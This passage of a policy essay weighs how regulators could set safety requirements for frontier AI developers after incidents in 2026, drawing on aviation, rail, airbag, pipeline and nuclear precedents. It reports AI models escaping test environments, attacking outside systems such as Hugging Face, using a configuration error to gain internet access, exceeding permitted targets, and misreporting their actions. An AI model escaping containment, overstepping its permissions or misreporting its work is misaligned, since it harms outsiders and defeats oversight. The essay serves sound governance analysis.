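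Better barriers would not change how models behave. To investigate one possible cause of misbehaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It had misbehaved less before this training, which suggests that flawed training tasks are part of the cause, although Anthropic does not think they explain everything.

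Requiring developers to produce a safety case before each large training run could cover both causes. A safety case is an evidence-backed argument, like the national security case in Ortega's proposal. The developer states an objective, argues that the system meets it, supplies the evidence and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). The system counts as unsafe unless the argument is convincing. The nuclear power and aviation industries use safety cases, mostly for decisions such as whether to build or operate something. Buhl and colleagues focus on the decision to release a model, but they note that a safety case could also inform the decision to start training one.

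OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents (safety cases) before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's guidelines require a colleague to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, as 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Each senior reviewer can veto the run, and training stops automatically if nobody answers a priority alarm in time. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every run that relies on a safety case if a new problem undermines it.

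OpenAI calls full safety cases something to aim for, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about them in frontier AI as nascent. Critics in other industries argue that safety cases can give false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues sketch an objective that would keep the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people below one in ten million a year, but no developer can calculate that chance. Developers would do better to defend narrower claims in early safety cases, such as that a model cannot reach an outside system from its training environment, and a regulator could require broader claims as methods improve.

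### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily paused work for a short time in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the conditions for restarting its largest reinforcement learning run. The other details in the table come from the companies' posts and The Tribune's report.

| What the company paused | For how long | What ended the pause | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
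| Anthropic: changes to its training environments | About a month from April | A rebuilt review process, with new certification for every repaired environment | More than 10% of environments, until staff had fixed them |
| OpenAI: research use of models that could run code or reach the internet | From July, varying by type of work | Separate clearance for each type of work under new controls | Many types of work, as of 18 August |
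| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Larger runs |
| OpenAI: its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements for the training environment | Some smaller experimental runs |
| Anthropic: hacking tests | Briefly for internal tests, longer for outside ones | Monitoring that blocks actions, stronger isolation and new conditions for outside testers | Tests that need internet access, which require separate arrangements |
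| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | A version of the monitor suited to training | Some environments, awaiting manual review or a better monitor |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Attacks by its own agents, repairs and a ban on internet access | Internet access during training |

Two other decisions do not fit the table. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company had already withdrawn its employees' access to a model built for long tasks, then restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks but said the delay was unrelated to any incident.

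The pauses in the table ended when a company decided it had met a condition, which is better than restarting on a fixed day whether or not the problem is solved. But each company wrote its own condition and judged its own compliance. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired the flaws they found in its live safeguards, but neither group had verified the repairs. OpenAI's August conditions also proved insufficient. It restarted its largest run on 28 August and had to pause again 23 days later, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

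A company can also meet demanding conditions and still miss the next weak point. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer. But in this effort the company overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, and the July disclosures concerned such tests.

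The companies did not agree on when a pause was necessary. In August OpenAI paused, while Anthropic maintained that the safeguards in its own report made pausing its most capable models unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI later argued for common standards partly because its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). A common requirement would set the restart condition in advance and have someone outside each company confirm that the company had met it.

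### What delay costs

A simple formula shows how the two dates affect the number of incidents. Suppose the short-term measure takes effect at time T1 and removes a share r of the risk. The longer-term measure removes the cause at time T2. With N developers, each having incidents at the same yearly rate:

Expected incidents = N × rate × [T1 + (1 − r)(T2 − T1)]

The full risk applies until the short-term measure takes effect at T1. That measure removes a share r of the risk, so 1 − r remains until the longer-term repair removes the rest at T2. In an invented example, six developers would each have 0.5 incidents a year without either measure. The short-term measure removes 60% of the risk after one month, and the repair is finished after twelve. The total before the repair is then 6 × 0.5 × [1/12 + 0.4 × 11/12] = 1.35 incidents, compared with 3.0 without the short-term measure. If the repair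 is a year late, the short-term measure has to last 23 months and the total rises to 2.55.

The rate may not stay constant. Developers run more tests each year, and Anthropic warns that monitoring and the removal of flawed training tasks both get harder as models advance. The last column assumes that the rate starts at 0.5 and rises steadily, doubling every year.

| Schedule | Incidents at a constant rate | Incidents if the rate doubles each year |
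|---|---|---|
| Repair after 12 months, no short-term measure | 3.00 | 4.33 |
| Short-term measure after 1 month, repair after 12 | 1.35 | 1.89 |
| Short-term measure after 1 month, repair after 24 | 2.55 | 5.35 |

If the incident rate is constant, delaying the repair by a year adds 1.20 incidents. If the rate keeps doubling, the same delay adds 3.46, because it falls when the risk is highest. A late repair is then worse than an on-time repair with no short-term measure.

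At the constant rate, each month's delay to the short-term measure adds 0.15 incidents, compared with 0.10 for each month's delay to the repair. Whenever a short-term measure removes more than half the risk, delaying it by a month adds more incidents than delaying the repair by a month. But a successful short-term measure can remove the pressure to finish the repair. In this example, the measure's benefit disappears if the repair is 16.5 months late.

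The formula treats every incident as equally serious, although an invented police tip and a break-in at a database company are very different. The most uncertain input is r, since no developer has published an estimate of how much risk its monitoring or isolation removes. For the Boeing 737 MAX, a regulator had such an estimate and relied on it too heavily.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused flight control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can require operators to correct every aircraft of one type by issuing a legally binding airworthiness directive. In an emergency a directive can take effect as soon as operators receive it.

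On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave operators three days to add an instruction to the flight manual. Pilots were to switch off the motors that adjust the horizontal part of the tail if the aircraft wrongly pitched down. Airlines could update the manuals with existing means, and inspectors could check them. But the directive did not mention the MCAS software, which remained unchanged, so safety depended on pilots recognising the fault within seconds while several alarms sounded.

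In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a change to the software, the 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The House transportation committee published the estimate a year later. The committee's chairman said the FAA had assumed that 99 crews in 100 would react correctly within ten seconds. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software activated, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off the motors that move the tail, as an FAA directive instructed, but could not move it by hand at the speed they were flying.

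If the fleet lasted 30 to 45 years, 15 crashes would average one every two or three years. Fewer than 400 of the expected thousands of aircraft were in service by March 2019, so the estimate implied a much smaller chance of a crash in the four months after the directive. One accident cannot prove the estimate wrong, but it suggests the FAA had overestimated r. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020, with new pilot training and software that compared two sensors.

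In AI, the nearest equivalent to the 2018 directive is a written instruction telling a model to stay within its permitted targets. A developer can add one in minutes, and it probably helps. But like the directive, it relies on correct behaviour when danger arises. The models at the UK's AI Security Institute had such instructions, and some still went beyond their permitted targets. A regulator should assume a low value of r for instructions until tests show otherwise, and require isolation or live monitoring as well.

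### Positive train control

American railways show what happens when the final deadline slips. In September 2008 a commuter train whose driver had been texting passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks the Federal Railroad Administration banned train crews from using personal phones on duty. Congress also required positive train control, which automatically slows or stops a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. Railways had until the end of 2015 to install it on lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

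The phone ban was a sound short-term measure because it was quick and addressed a known danger, though it didn't protect against a driver falling asleep. The longer-term measure would remove the cause, but its deadline was optimistic. Railways had to equip thousands of locomotives, obtain radio frequencies and make their systems work together, because their trains run on one another's tracks. They had filed plans in 2010 but faced few consequences for falling behind.

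By 2015 most railways were far from finished. Several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some chemicals rather than break the law. Congress could not punish nearly the whole industry without stopping much of the country's rail traffic, so it moved the deadline to the end of 2018. Railways that had installed all their equipment and met other conditions could get up to two more years. This time the law required yearly targets and progress reports, and the regulator could fine a railway that missed its targets. By December 2020 the system was working on all the required lines, about 57,500 miles.

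In December 2017, two years after the original deadline for positive train control, an Amtrak train took a bend too fast at DuPont, Washington, and three people died. Investigators concluded that positive train control would have prevented the accident. Congress might have avoided some of the five-year delay by setting the yearly targets in 2008, when it could still have acted against individual railways as they fell behind. Similarly, an AI containment standard due in twelve months should have a first outside test after three or four months, with consequences for developers that miss it.

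### The Takata recall

The recall of airbags made by the Japanese supplier Takata had a different constraint, a shortage of parts. The inflators contained a chemical that broke down over years of heat and humidity, so they could burst when an airbag opened and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. The recall eventually covered about 67 million inflators in the United States, in cars from 19 manufacturers, and nobody could make that many replacements at once.

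In November 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration took charge of the schedule. It grouped cars by risk, based mainly on their age and the climate they were driven in, and gave the riskier groups earlier dates. Older cars in hot, humid states such as Florida came near the front. The inflators in some Hondas from 2001 to 2003 burst in up to half of laboratory tests, so in 2016 the agency told owners to drive those cars only to a dealer for repair.

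Some cars first received a new inflator of the same faulty design. This was a reasonable short-term measure because the chemical takes years to degrade, but those owners had to return later for a permanent replacement. In 2014, where parts were short, Toyota dealers disabled the front passenger airbag and told owners to leave the seat empty. This was riskier because anyone who sat there anyway would have no front airbag in a crash.

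A regulator could rank AI work in the same way. Hacking tests that run with safeguards off and any outside connection would come first, whichever developer ran them. Training runs in which models use tools might come next, and everyday use by employees later. OpenAI adopted a similar order in August, when it applied its strictest security to Astra and to all hacking-related work. The recall also shows that a staged schedule is less effective when the regulator cannot reach the product. Millions of cars still had old inflators years after the last groups' dates because their owners never brought them in, and people who have downloaded an AI model are even harder to reach.

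### Deadlines tied to the next model

Fixed deadlines are harder to set because AI developers replace their models so quickly. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. But on other alignment tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission.

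Suppose a short-term measure removes 60% of the risk for the first six months, but a new model then reduces that to 30%. With this setback, the formula gives an expected 1.80 incidents over the year instead of 1.35, even though every developer has met every deadline.

One solution is to require the developer to comply before it starts its next training run or releases its next model. OpenAI already does something like this internally. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

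Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that the whole industry adopt limits tied to capability. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower numbers mean better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

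Perplexity would be hard to use in a legal requirement. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are difficult to compare between developers and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, endorsed capability limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but did not say how to enforce them.

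Tying the deadline to the next training run is simpler, but it gives the developer some control over the date. A company could rush to start a large run before the requirement took effect, or keep extending an old run and call the result an update. The rule would therefore need to count additional training, whatever the developer called it. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues require a new one when further training exceeds 10% of the computing used in the model's first training stage. Three updates of 4% each would together exceed that limit.

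A calendar deadline can then cover a developer that never reaches the trigger. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and to revise them sooner if further training changes what a model can do. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models used inside the company only in some cases. An industry-wide requirement would have to include them, since an unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face.

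An order could set both kinds of deadline and apply whichever comes first, as the US nuclear regulator did after Fukushima. The periods in this schedule are illustrative.

| Measure | Event that makes it due | Latest date | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt notice | Discovery of an incident | 3 days after discovery | Time of discovery in the company's records |
| Inventory of outside connections | Next test with safeguards reduced | 2 weeks after the order | List matches network logs |
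| Limits on high-risk tests | Next test with safeguards reduced | Day of the order | No such test without an isolation check |
| Live monitoring | Next test or training run with tools | 1 month after the order | A staged violation sets off the alarm and stops the run |
| Tested containment standard | Next large training run | 12 months after the order | Outsiders attack the environment and cannot get out |
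| Safety case | Every large training run | 12 months after the order | An independent reviewer accepts the argument |

The last two rows of the schedule pose a problem. A developer might want to begin a large run in the third month, before the regulator has finished the containment standard or licensed anyone to review a safety case. The regulator would then have to either allow the run under the short-term measures or make the developer wait. Waiting would amount to a pause whose length depended on the regulator's progress. The regulator should therefore tie a requirement to the next run only if it can have the standard and the reviewers ready in time.

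## What the regulator has to know

A regulator that makes developers wait for a containment standard needs people who can write the standard and others who can tell a sound safety case from a weak one. For any industry-wide requirement, a regulator has to know what caused the failure, which remedy would work, how soon firms can carry it out, and whether they have done so. These tasks require different skills, and a regulator may be good at one and poor at another.

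### How missing knowledge spoils a requirement

A regulator has to know what caused a failure to order the right fix. If a regulator had relied on Anthropic's first explanation, that Claude mistook real targets for simulations, it might have required every developer to tell models more clearly when they were on the real internet. Anthropic's later experiments suggest that this would have achieved little.

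A regulator can know the cause of a problem and still choose a poor remedy, as the FAA did in its 2018 directive on the 737 MAX. When Congress required positive train control, it chose the right remedy but misjudged how long it would take to implement.

Checking comes last and is easy to neglect. After Browns Ferry, an inspector could see that a plant had wrapped its cables, but only a fire test could show whether the wrapping worked. Similarly, an inspector can easily see that a developer has a monitor running, but finding out whether it would catch a model breaking out takes much more skill.

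### The pipeline directives of 2021

American fuel pipelines show what happens when a regulator has the legal power to act but few specialists. On 7 May 2021 the Colonial Pipeline Company learned that criminals had put ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays, on its business network. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Gordon 2021), GAO testimony to the Senate, explains that the company then disconnected some of the systems that control the pipeline, to protect them. That stopped the flow of fuel and caused petrol shortages across the south-east. There was no sign that the criminals had reached the control systems.

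The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. Until the attack it had relied on voluntary guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022). Its pipeline branch had one full-time post in 2014 and six from 2015 to 2018, according to GAO. In February 2019 a TSA official told Congress that five people oversaw 2.7 million miles of pipeline and that none had cybersecurity expertise, according to FCW's *TSA's pipeline security team has five employees* (2019). By June 2021 the branch had 34 staff by Gordon's count and 39 by TSA's. An internal assessment completed in the month of the attack concluded that TSA lacked qualified cybersecurity staff and needed 41% more posts for its pipeline work.

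TSA still issued its first directive within three weeks. The requirements demanded little technical judgement from the agency. Operators of critical pipelines had to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents and compare their practices with TSA's existing guidelines. The law firm Hogan Lovells gives the deadlines as 4 June for the coordinator and 27 June for the comparison.

The second directive took effect on 26 July and prescribed technical measures, but TSA kept the text confidential. A press article based on unnamed sources, reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list, described measures ranging from antivirus protection to changing every password, with deadlines of 60 to 365 days.

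Operators complained that TSA had not consulted them properly and that the measures ignored differences between their systems. Dragos' *How to Implement the Revised TSA Pipeline Security Directive* adds that much of the equipment built into pipelines could not easily meet the requirements. The Record reports that Dragos' chief executive called the directive "a perfect example of what not to do with a regulatory process". Dragos sells security to infrastructure companies, so it is not a neutral judge.

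Operators could ask TSA to approve an alternative to any measure, and TSA received more than 380 such requests. It had processed 41 of them by mid-2022, according to Nextgov's *TSA Implements 'Surge Team' to Allow Pipeline Industry Flexibility on Security Directives* (2022). At that pace the rest would have taken most of a decade, so TSA set up a special team of cybersecurity experts, policy writers and lawyers to handle them. TSA had to make hundreds of technical decisions because it had prescribed details it did not know enough about.

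The operators' warnings about disruption look exaggerated. Operators raised the possibility in fewer than ten notifications to TSA, and the federal pipeline safety agency found no real risk in any of them. However, operators still waiting for an answer may not yet have carried out the measures that worried them.

### The move to required outcomes

In July 2022 TSA replaced the prescribed measures with four outcomes, which DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023) sets out. An operator had to make sure its control systems could keep running safely if its office network was compromised, which addressed the reason Colonial's fuel stopped flowing. It also had to keep intruders out of critical systems, monitor those systems continuously, and install security updates promptly, starting with the greatest risks. Each operator wrote a plan with its own measures and dates, which TSA had to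 approve.

| Duty | 2021 directives | 2022 directives |
|---|---|---|
| Report an incident | Within 12 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Technical measures | Listed by TSA | Chosen by the operator to reach four outcomes |
| Dates for those measures | 60 to 365 days, set by TSA | Set in the operator's plan, with TSA's approval |
| Security updates | Fixed time limits, revised in December 2021 | Promptly, according to risk |
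| Implementation plan | None | Due in 90 days, by 25 October 2022 |
| Testing | Yearly design review by an outside firm | Yearly plan for assessing the measures |

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, advised TSA on both the 2021 and 2022 versions, so general cybersecurity expertise does not explain the improvement. By 2022, however, TSA had more specialists and a year of submissions from operators, which showed what their equipment could and could not do. Fourteen months after the attack, TSA had 51 employees supporting pipeline cybersecurity, according to its head's written answers for the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Mr. David P. Pekoske* (2022). Nineteen of them were cybersecurity professionals, and TSA was hiring another 25.

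TSA's checks on compliance remained weak. The department's inspector general reported in 2023 that several operators had failed to meet at least one requirement of the second directive, according to HSToday. TSA had sent warning notices and agreed action plans, but it could not easily tell the auditors which requirements were still unresolved, because it had no formal system for tracking them. GAO had already found in 2018 that TSA had gone more than five years without tracking what became of its recommendations to pipeline companies. The July 2023 version of the directive required operators to report their test results every year and to assess all their measures every three years, according to Inside Cybersecurity.

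*Surface Transportation* (Sherman, 2024), another GAO statement, cites a January 2024 finding that TSA's directives did not match leading practices against ransomware, the threat that had prompted them. As of November 2024, TSA had only proposed a permanent rule. Around the end of 2025, it was still renewing the paperwork for the second directive, according to its *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review*.

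None of these audits showed how much harder the pipelines had become to attack, but they do suggest how much an inexpert regulator can safely demand at once. TSA's first directive needed only a change to the reporting deadline and a clearer definition of an incident. The second required TSA to know what would work in a pipeline's control system and how long it would take, and it needed rewriting within a year.

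### Rules, principles and approved plans

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines the choice TSA faced between prescribing measures and prescribing outcomes. A rule tells developers what to do, for example to test a model for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. A principle states an aim, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Rules give firms more certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to change, but firms can't be sure what will satisfy them. Requirements can fall anywhere between the two, so policymakers have to decide how specific each one should be and who should fill in the details.

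A plan that the developer writes and the regulator approves falls within that range. The regulator sets the outcome, the developer proposes how and when to reach it, and approval makes the proposal binding. The table shows how each of the three approaches would apply to isolating an AI test.

| Approach | Example | When the regulator needs expertise | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | No test machine may have an open internet connection | Before issuing the rule | Wrong measures or dates, followed by requests for exceptions |
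| Broad principle | Tests must not endanger outsiders | At every inspection and dispute | Developers decide for themselves what is safe enough |
| Approved plan | The developer sets out how it will isolate its tests, and by when | At approval and again at inspection | Approval of weak plans |

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. Requirements would become more specific as knowledge improved. The recommendation rests on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that do not match the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information,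 that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. They accept that more detailed rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

The events of 2026 support several of these assumptions. Developers found new weaknesses in their own safeguards month after month, and much of what regulators knew came from the companies. The assumption that judging a practice is easier than writing a rule is more doubtful. It's probably true of a test environment's layout, because a competent engineer can review a design that she could not have drawn up. It's less clearly true of a monitor for reckless models, because even its developer may not know what it misses. The 2023 audit of TSA covered the prescriptive version of the directive, so it does not show that approved plans work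 worse. But an agency that struggled to track one list of measures would find it harder to track a different list for each company.

The regulator can use different approaches for different requirements. The check for an open connection can be a rule immediately, since a generalist with network logs can enforce it. A plan with dates is more suitable for work on model behaviour, because nobody could yet write a detailed rule with any confidence. A bare principle is the riskiest option for a regulator with few specialists, because it postpones all the difficult judgements until an inspection, when the company knows far more than the inspector.

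### Does an approved plan leave the regulator dependent on the firms?

A developer that writes its own plan also chooses what to tell the regulator. TSA had this problem before the Colonial attack. It asked the operators of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems to identify their critical facilities so that it could choose which ones to inspect. At least 34 of the 100 reported that they had none, according to Gordon. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and important FAA staff did not know how powerful the MCAS software had become.

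The best reply is that a regulator that wrote the rules itself would still not be independent, because detailed rules need detailed information, and most of that comes from the firms. TSA changed its fixed time limits for security updates within five months, after hearing from the industry. Approved plans at least put the information in writing, with dates. If four of five plans cover internal software servers, the regulator can ask why the fifth does not. It also learns what is feasible, since a developer that says a safeguard will take two years has to explain why a competitor needs six months.

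Comparing developers won't reveal a mistake they have all made, such as relying on the kind of monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The regulator therefore needs some evidence that the developers did not select, such as raw network logs or an outside team's attempt to break out of the test environment. It must also be able to reject a plan, and it should define the important terms itself, as TSA eventually did for pipelines when it clarified what made a facility critical.

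### How much expertise AI regulators have

The European AI Office added 38 staff in summer 2026, about the time the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. It had reported more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them promote AI research and use rather than supervise models. The office can demand plenty of documents, but the number of staff who can find flaws in them matters more and is harder to establish from the total headcount.

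The UK's AI Security Institute has deeper technical knowledge. It grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Yet models went beyond their permitted targets in its tests in July. Experts in measuring what a model can do may still need help containing it.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with their developers. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Two of the centre's leading figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, left around mid-2026.

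The FRONTIER Act would give almost all the work to a new Under Secretary for AI Security rather than build on this centre, which the July text never mentions. The bill creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions. It authorises no budget for the office, gives it no special hiring powers and lets it charge only limited fees. An earlier draft would have given the existing centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

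The Under Secretary's first rules would be due within 180 days. Even TSA, an established agency with a budget and a pipeline branch, had only 19 cybersecurity professionals working on pipelines 14 months after the Colonial attack. A new office could easily spend most of its 180 days recruiting. It would then have to rely on whatever the developers already do, or issue technical requirements it could not defend. Congress could reduce the problem by funding the office before the 180 days begin, or by transferring the centre's staff to it.

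### Outside investigators

A regulator without enough specialists can bring in outside ones. METR's 26 August report on the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders can help explain what caused an incident. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's account emphasised agents that were stuck and looking for answers, but METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. If that is right, hiding the answers more carefully would leave much of the reason for the attack in place.

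METR published five weeks after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack, which is fast enough to inform a longer-term requirement but too slow for the first emergency measures. But METR can work only with developers' consent. It cannot compel them to hand over records, and it needs their cooperation to study their next models, so it has a reason to avoid offending them.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, avoids this conflict. It can subpoena evidence, and it writes no safety rules, so it has none to defend. It also brings in the manufacturer's engineers, who know the aircraft best, but directs their work. Congress could give an AI investigator the same powers and let it hire METR or a similar group for particular cases. Until then, a regulator that relies on such reports should find out who chose the records the investigators saw.

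### Verification organisations

Independent verification organisations would be most useful for checking. One that assessed several developers would see more test environments than any single company does, and would learn which repairs fail in practice. It could also pay higher salaries than a government agency can.

An assessor has a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays it, because a strict assessor risks losing the work to a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling mortgage securities paid for the ratings. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding, but disclosure alone does not remove the incentive. A safer arrangement would be for the regulator to assign an assessor to each developer and collect the fee itself. The auditors that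 companies hire under the White House accord raise the same concern.

An assessor may also have to judge its own work. A company like Irregular could build a test environment for a developer and later, as a licensed organisation or a subcontractor to one, report on whether the developer's tests were safe. The licence should prohibit this. Licensed organisations also cannot replace the regulator's specialists altogether, because the regulator still has to decide who is competent to hold a licence.

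### Inspectors inside the companies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and most plants have at least two. These resident inspectors have an office on the site and can go wherever regular employees can, without announcing where they are going. They see whether a repair works in day-to-day operation, which a yearly audit may miss, and they get a sense of how long work at that plant actually takes.

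Inspectors who work beside a company's staff for years can come to see things as the company does. The NRC therefore pays its inspectors itself and generally limits them to seven years at one plant. Familiarity can also make inspectors less attentive. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had a near miss before Three Mile Island, found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout the years the hole was forming.

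A resident inspector at an AI developer would need live access to network logs, the alarm system and the records of test runs, and the authority to stage a forbidden action to see whether anyone responded. Her work would be closer to a security engineer's than to a traditional inspector's. Developers would worry about her leaving with their secrets, particularly if she later joined a competitor. Banning her from working for any developer for a year or two afterward would protect both sides, but it would also make the post harder to fill. TSA's experience suggests that retraining traditional inspectors instead would be worse. In 2020 it trained 20 of its transport inspectors as a field team for pipelines, and a year later its own assessment found that it still lacked people qualified in cybersecurity.

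### Secondment

Secondment brings in the people who know best what is feasible. An engineer on loan from a developer could tell the regulator whether live monitoring takes one month or six to install, and which parts of a proposed standard would stop useful work without making it safer. TSA would have benefited from an engineer on loan from a pipeline company in June 2021, before it issued its second directive.

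The engineer's loyalties are a problem because she will return to an employer that the requirement binds. Even if she is scrupulous, she may regard her company's practices as normal and a competitor's as strange. She would also see competitors' confidential plans. The regulator can keep her away from decisions about individual firms and limit her to advising on common standards and dates, preferably alongside people from other developers. It should publish who advised on what.

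Staff borrowed from universities and other government agencies have less of this conflict, but they may have the wrong expertise. CISA's specialists understood ransomware very well in 2021, but the measures they helped TSA choose did not suit much pipeline equipment. The equivalent mistake for AI would be to borrow excellent network security experts who have never run a large training job.

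## How the number of developers changes the task

Specialists who can judge an AI developer's safeguards are scarce, so the number of developers they have to cover matters. A regulator with 40 technical staff has almost seven for each firm if it regulates six firms, two for every three firms if it regulates 60, and one for every 15 firms if it regulates 600.

With six firms, the regulator can find out how each one builds its test environments before it writes a requirement. It can agree on a feasible deadline with each firm, inspect all of them, and notice at once if one refuses to answer. With 600, it has to rely on forms and inspect only a sample of firms, and it may take months to notice that a firm has ignored a letter.

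### The drawbacks of a small group

A developer has more bargaining power with the regulator when there are few developers. Closing one of six would stop roughly a sixth of the industry's work and cut off customers who depend on its models, so the firm may doubt that the regulator would do it. Firms that fall behind schedule together have even more bargaining power, as American railways did in 2015, when Congress postponed the deadline for positive train control.

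A small industry also has more influence over its regulator, because the regulator gets most of its information from the same few companies and recruits from them. Officials who later want to work in the field also have few likely employers, so with six developers, an official who offends two of them loses a third of her options.

With few developers, there are also few incidents to learn from. At the invented rate used earlier, 0.5 incidents per developer a year, six independent developers would have three incidents in an average year. If the regulator introduced a measure that had no effect, there would still be about a 20% chance of one incident or none the following year, which would make the measure look successful. Sixty developers would have 30 incidents in an average year, and the chance of that number falling by half or more after an ineffective measure would be only about 0.2%.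 A regulator of six firms therefore has to learn mostly from near misses and staged tests.

A rule that covers only six firms can also seem to target one of them. After the Hugging Face break-in, many people would have seen any requirement about internal software servers as a punishment for OpenAI. The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish a particular party without a trial, but courts have allowed laws that single out one company to prevent harm. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a law that named the Russian software company Kaspersky and banned government use of its products. Suspicion of unfairness is harder to overcome than the legal objection, and the regulator can best address it with evidence that other developers have the same weakness.

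### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

American nuclear operators benefited from being few. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the industry to set and police its own standards, and two months later, in December 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had a strong motive, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how this shared danger led companies to discipline one another.

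INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each site. Some are permanent inspectors, some are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest work for other utilities and join for a single visit. Each inspection takes five to six weeks, including two on site. INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years when the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it as a possible model for the oil industry.

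An inspection of that size takes about 110 weeks of one person's work. A regulator with 40 specialists, each working 46 weeks a year, could carry out about 17 such inspections annually if its staff did nothing else. It could inspect each of six firms nearly three times a year, each of 60 firms about once every three and a half years, or each of 600 firms about once every 36 years.

Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives of all the utilities and tells them every site's grade, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why at the meeting. A 5 leads to a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The grades also affect each utility's premiums at an insurer the utilities jointly own, and a utility that left INPO would risk losing that insurance.

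INPO proved its influence at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on duty, and found the owner's response inadequate. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

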